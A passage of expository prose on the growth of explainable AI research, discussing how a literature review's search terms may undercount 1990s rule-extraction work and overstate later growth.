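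The size of the field changed far more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* considered about 350 articles and found only sporadic work in the 1970s and 1980s, some attention in the 1990s, rising interest from 2000 and a recognised body of research after 2010. It attributes the growth of the last decade mainly to the popularity of machine learning, especially deep learning. Artificial intelligence as a whole also grew, from 1.3% of all peer-reviewed research in 2011 to 3.8% in 2020, according to figures that Barredo Arrieta cites.

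The growth reported in that review partly reflects its search terms. The review began with searches for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning", and covered only the first ten pages of results. People who extracted rules in the 1990s rarely used those phrases. The review then followed the reference lists of the articles it had found, which would recover an older paper only if the newer literature still cited it. Rule extraction had its own surveys and terms, so the search probably undercounts it in the early years and makes the later growth look steeper.

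Even with that correction, the evidence points to a decline in whole-model simplification's share of research. Its share fell mainly because many new researchers entered the field and most of them worked on something else. The exception is rule extraction from SVMs, which also declined in number and had largely ended before the survey's count began.
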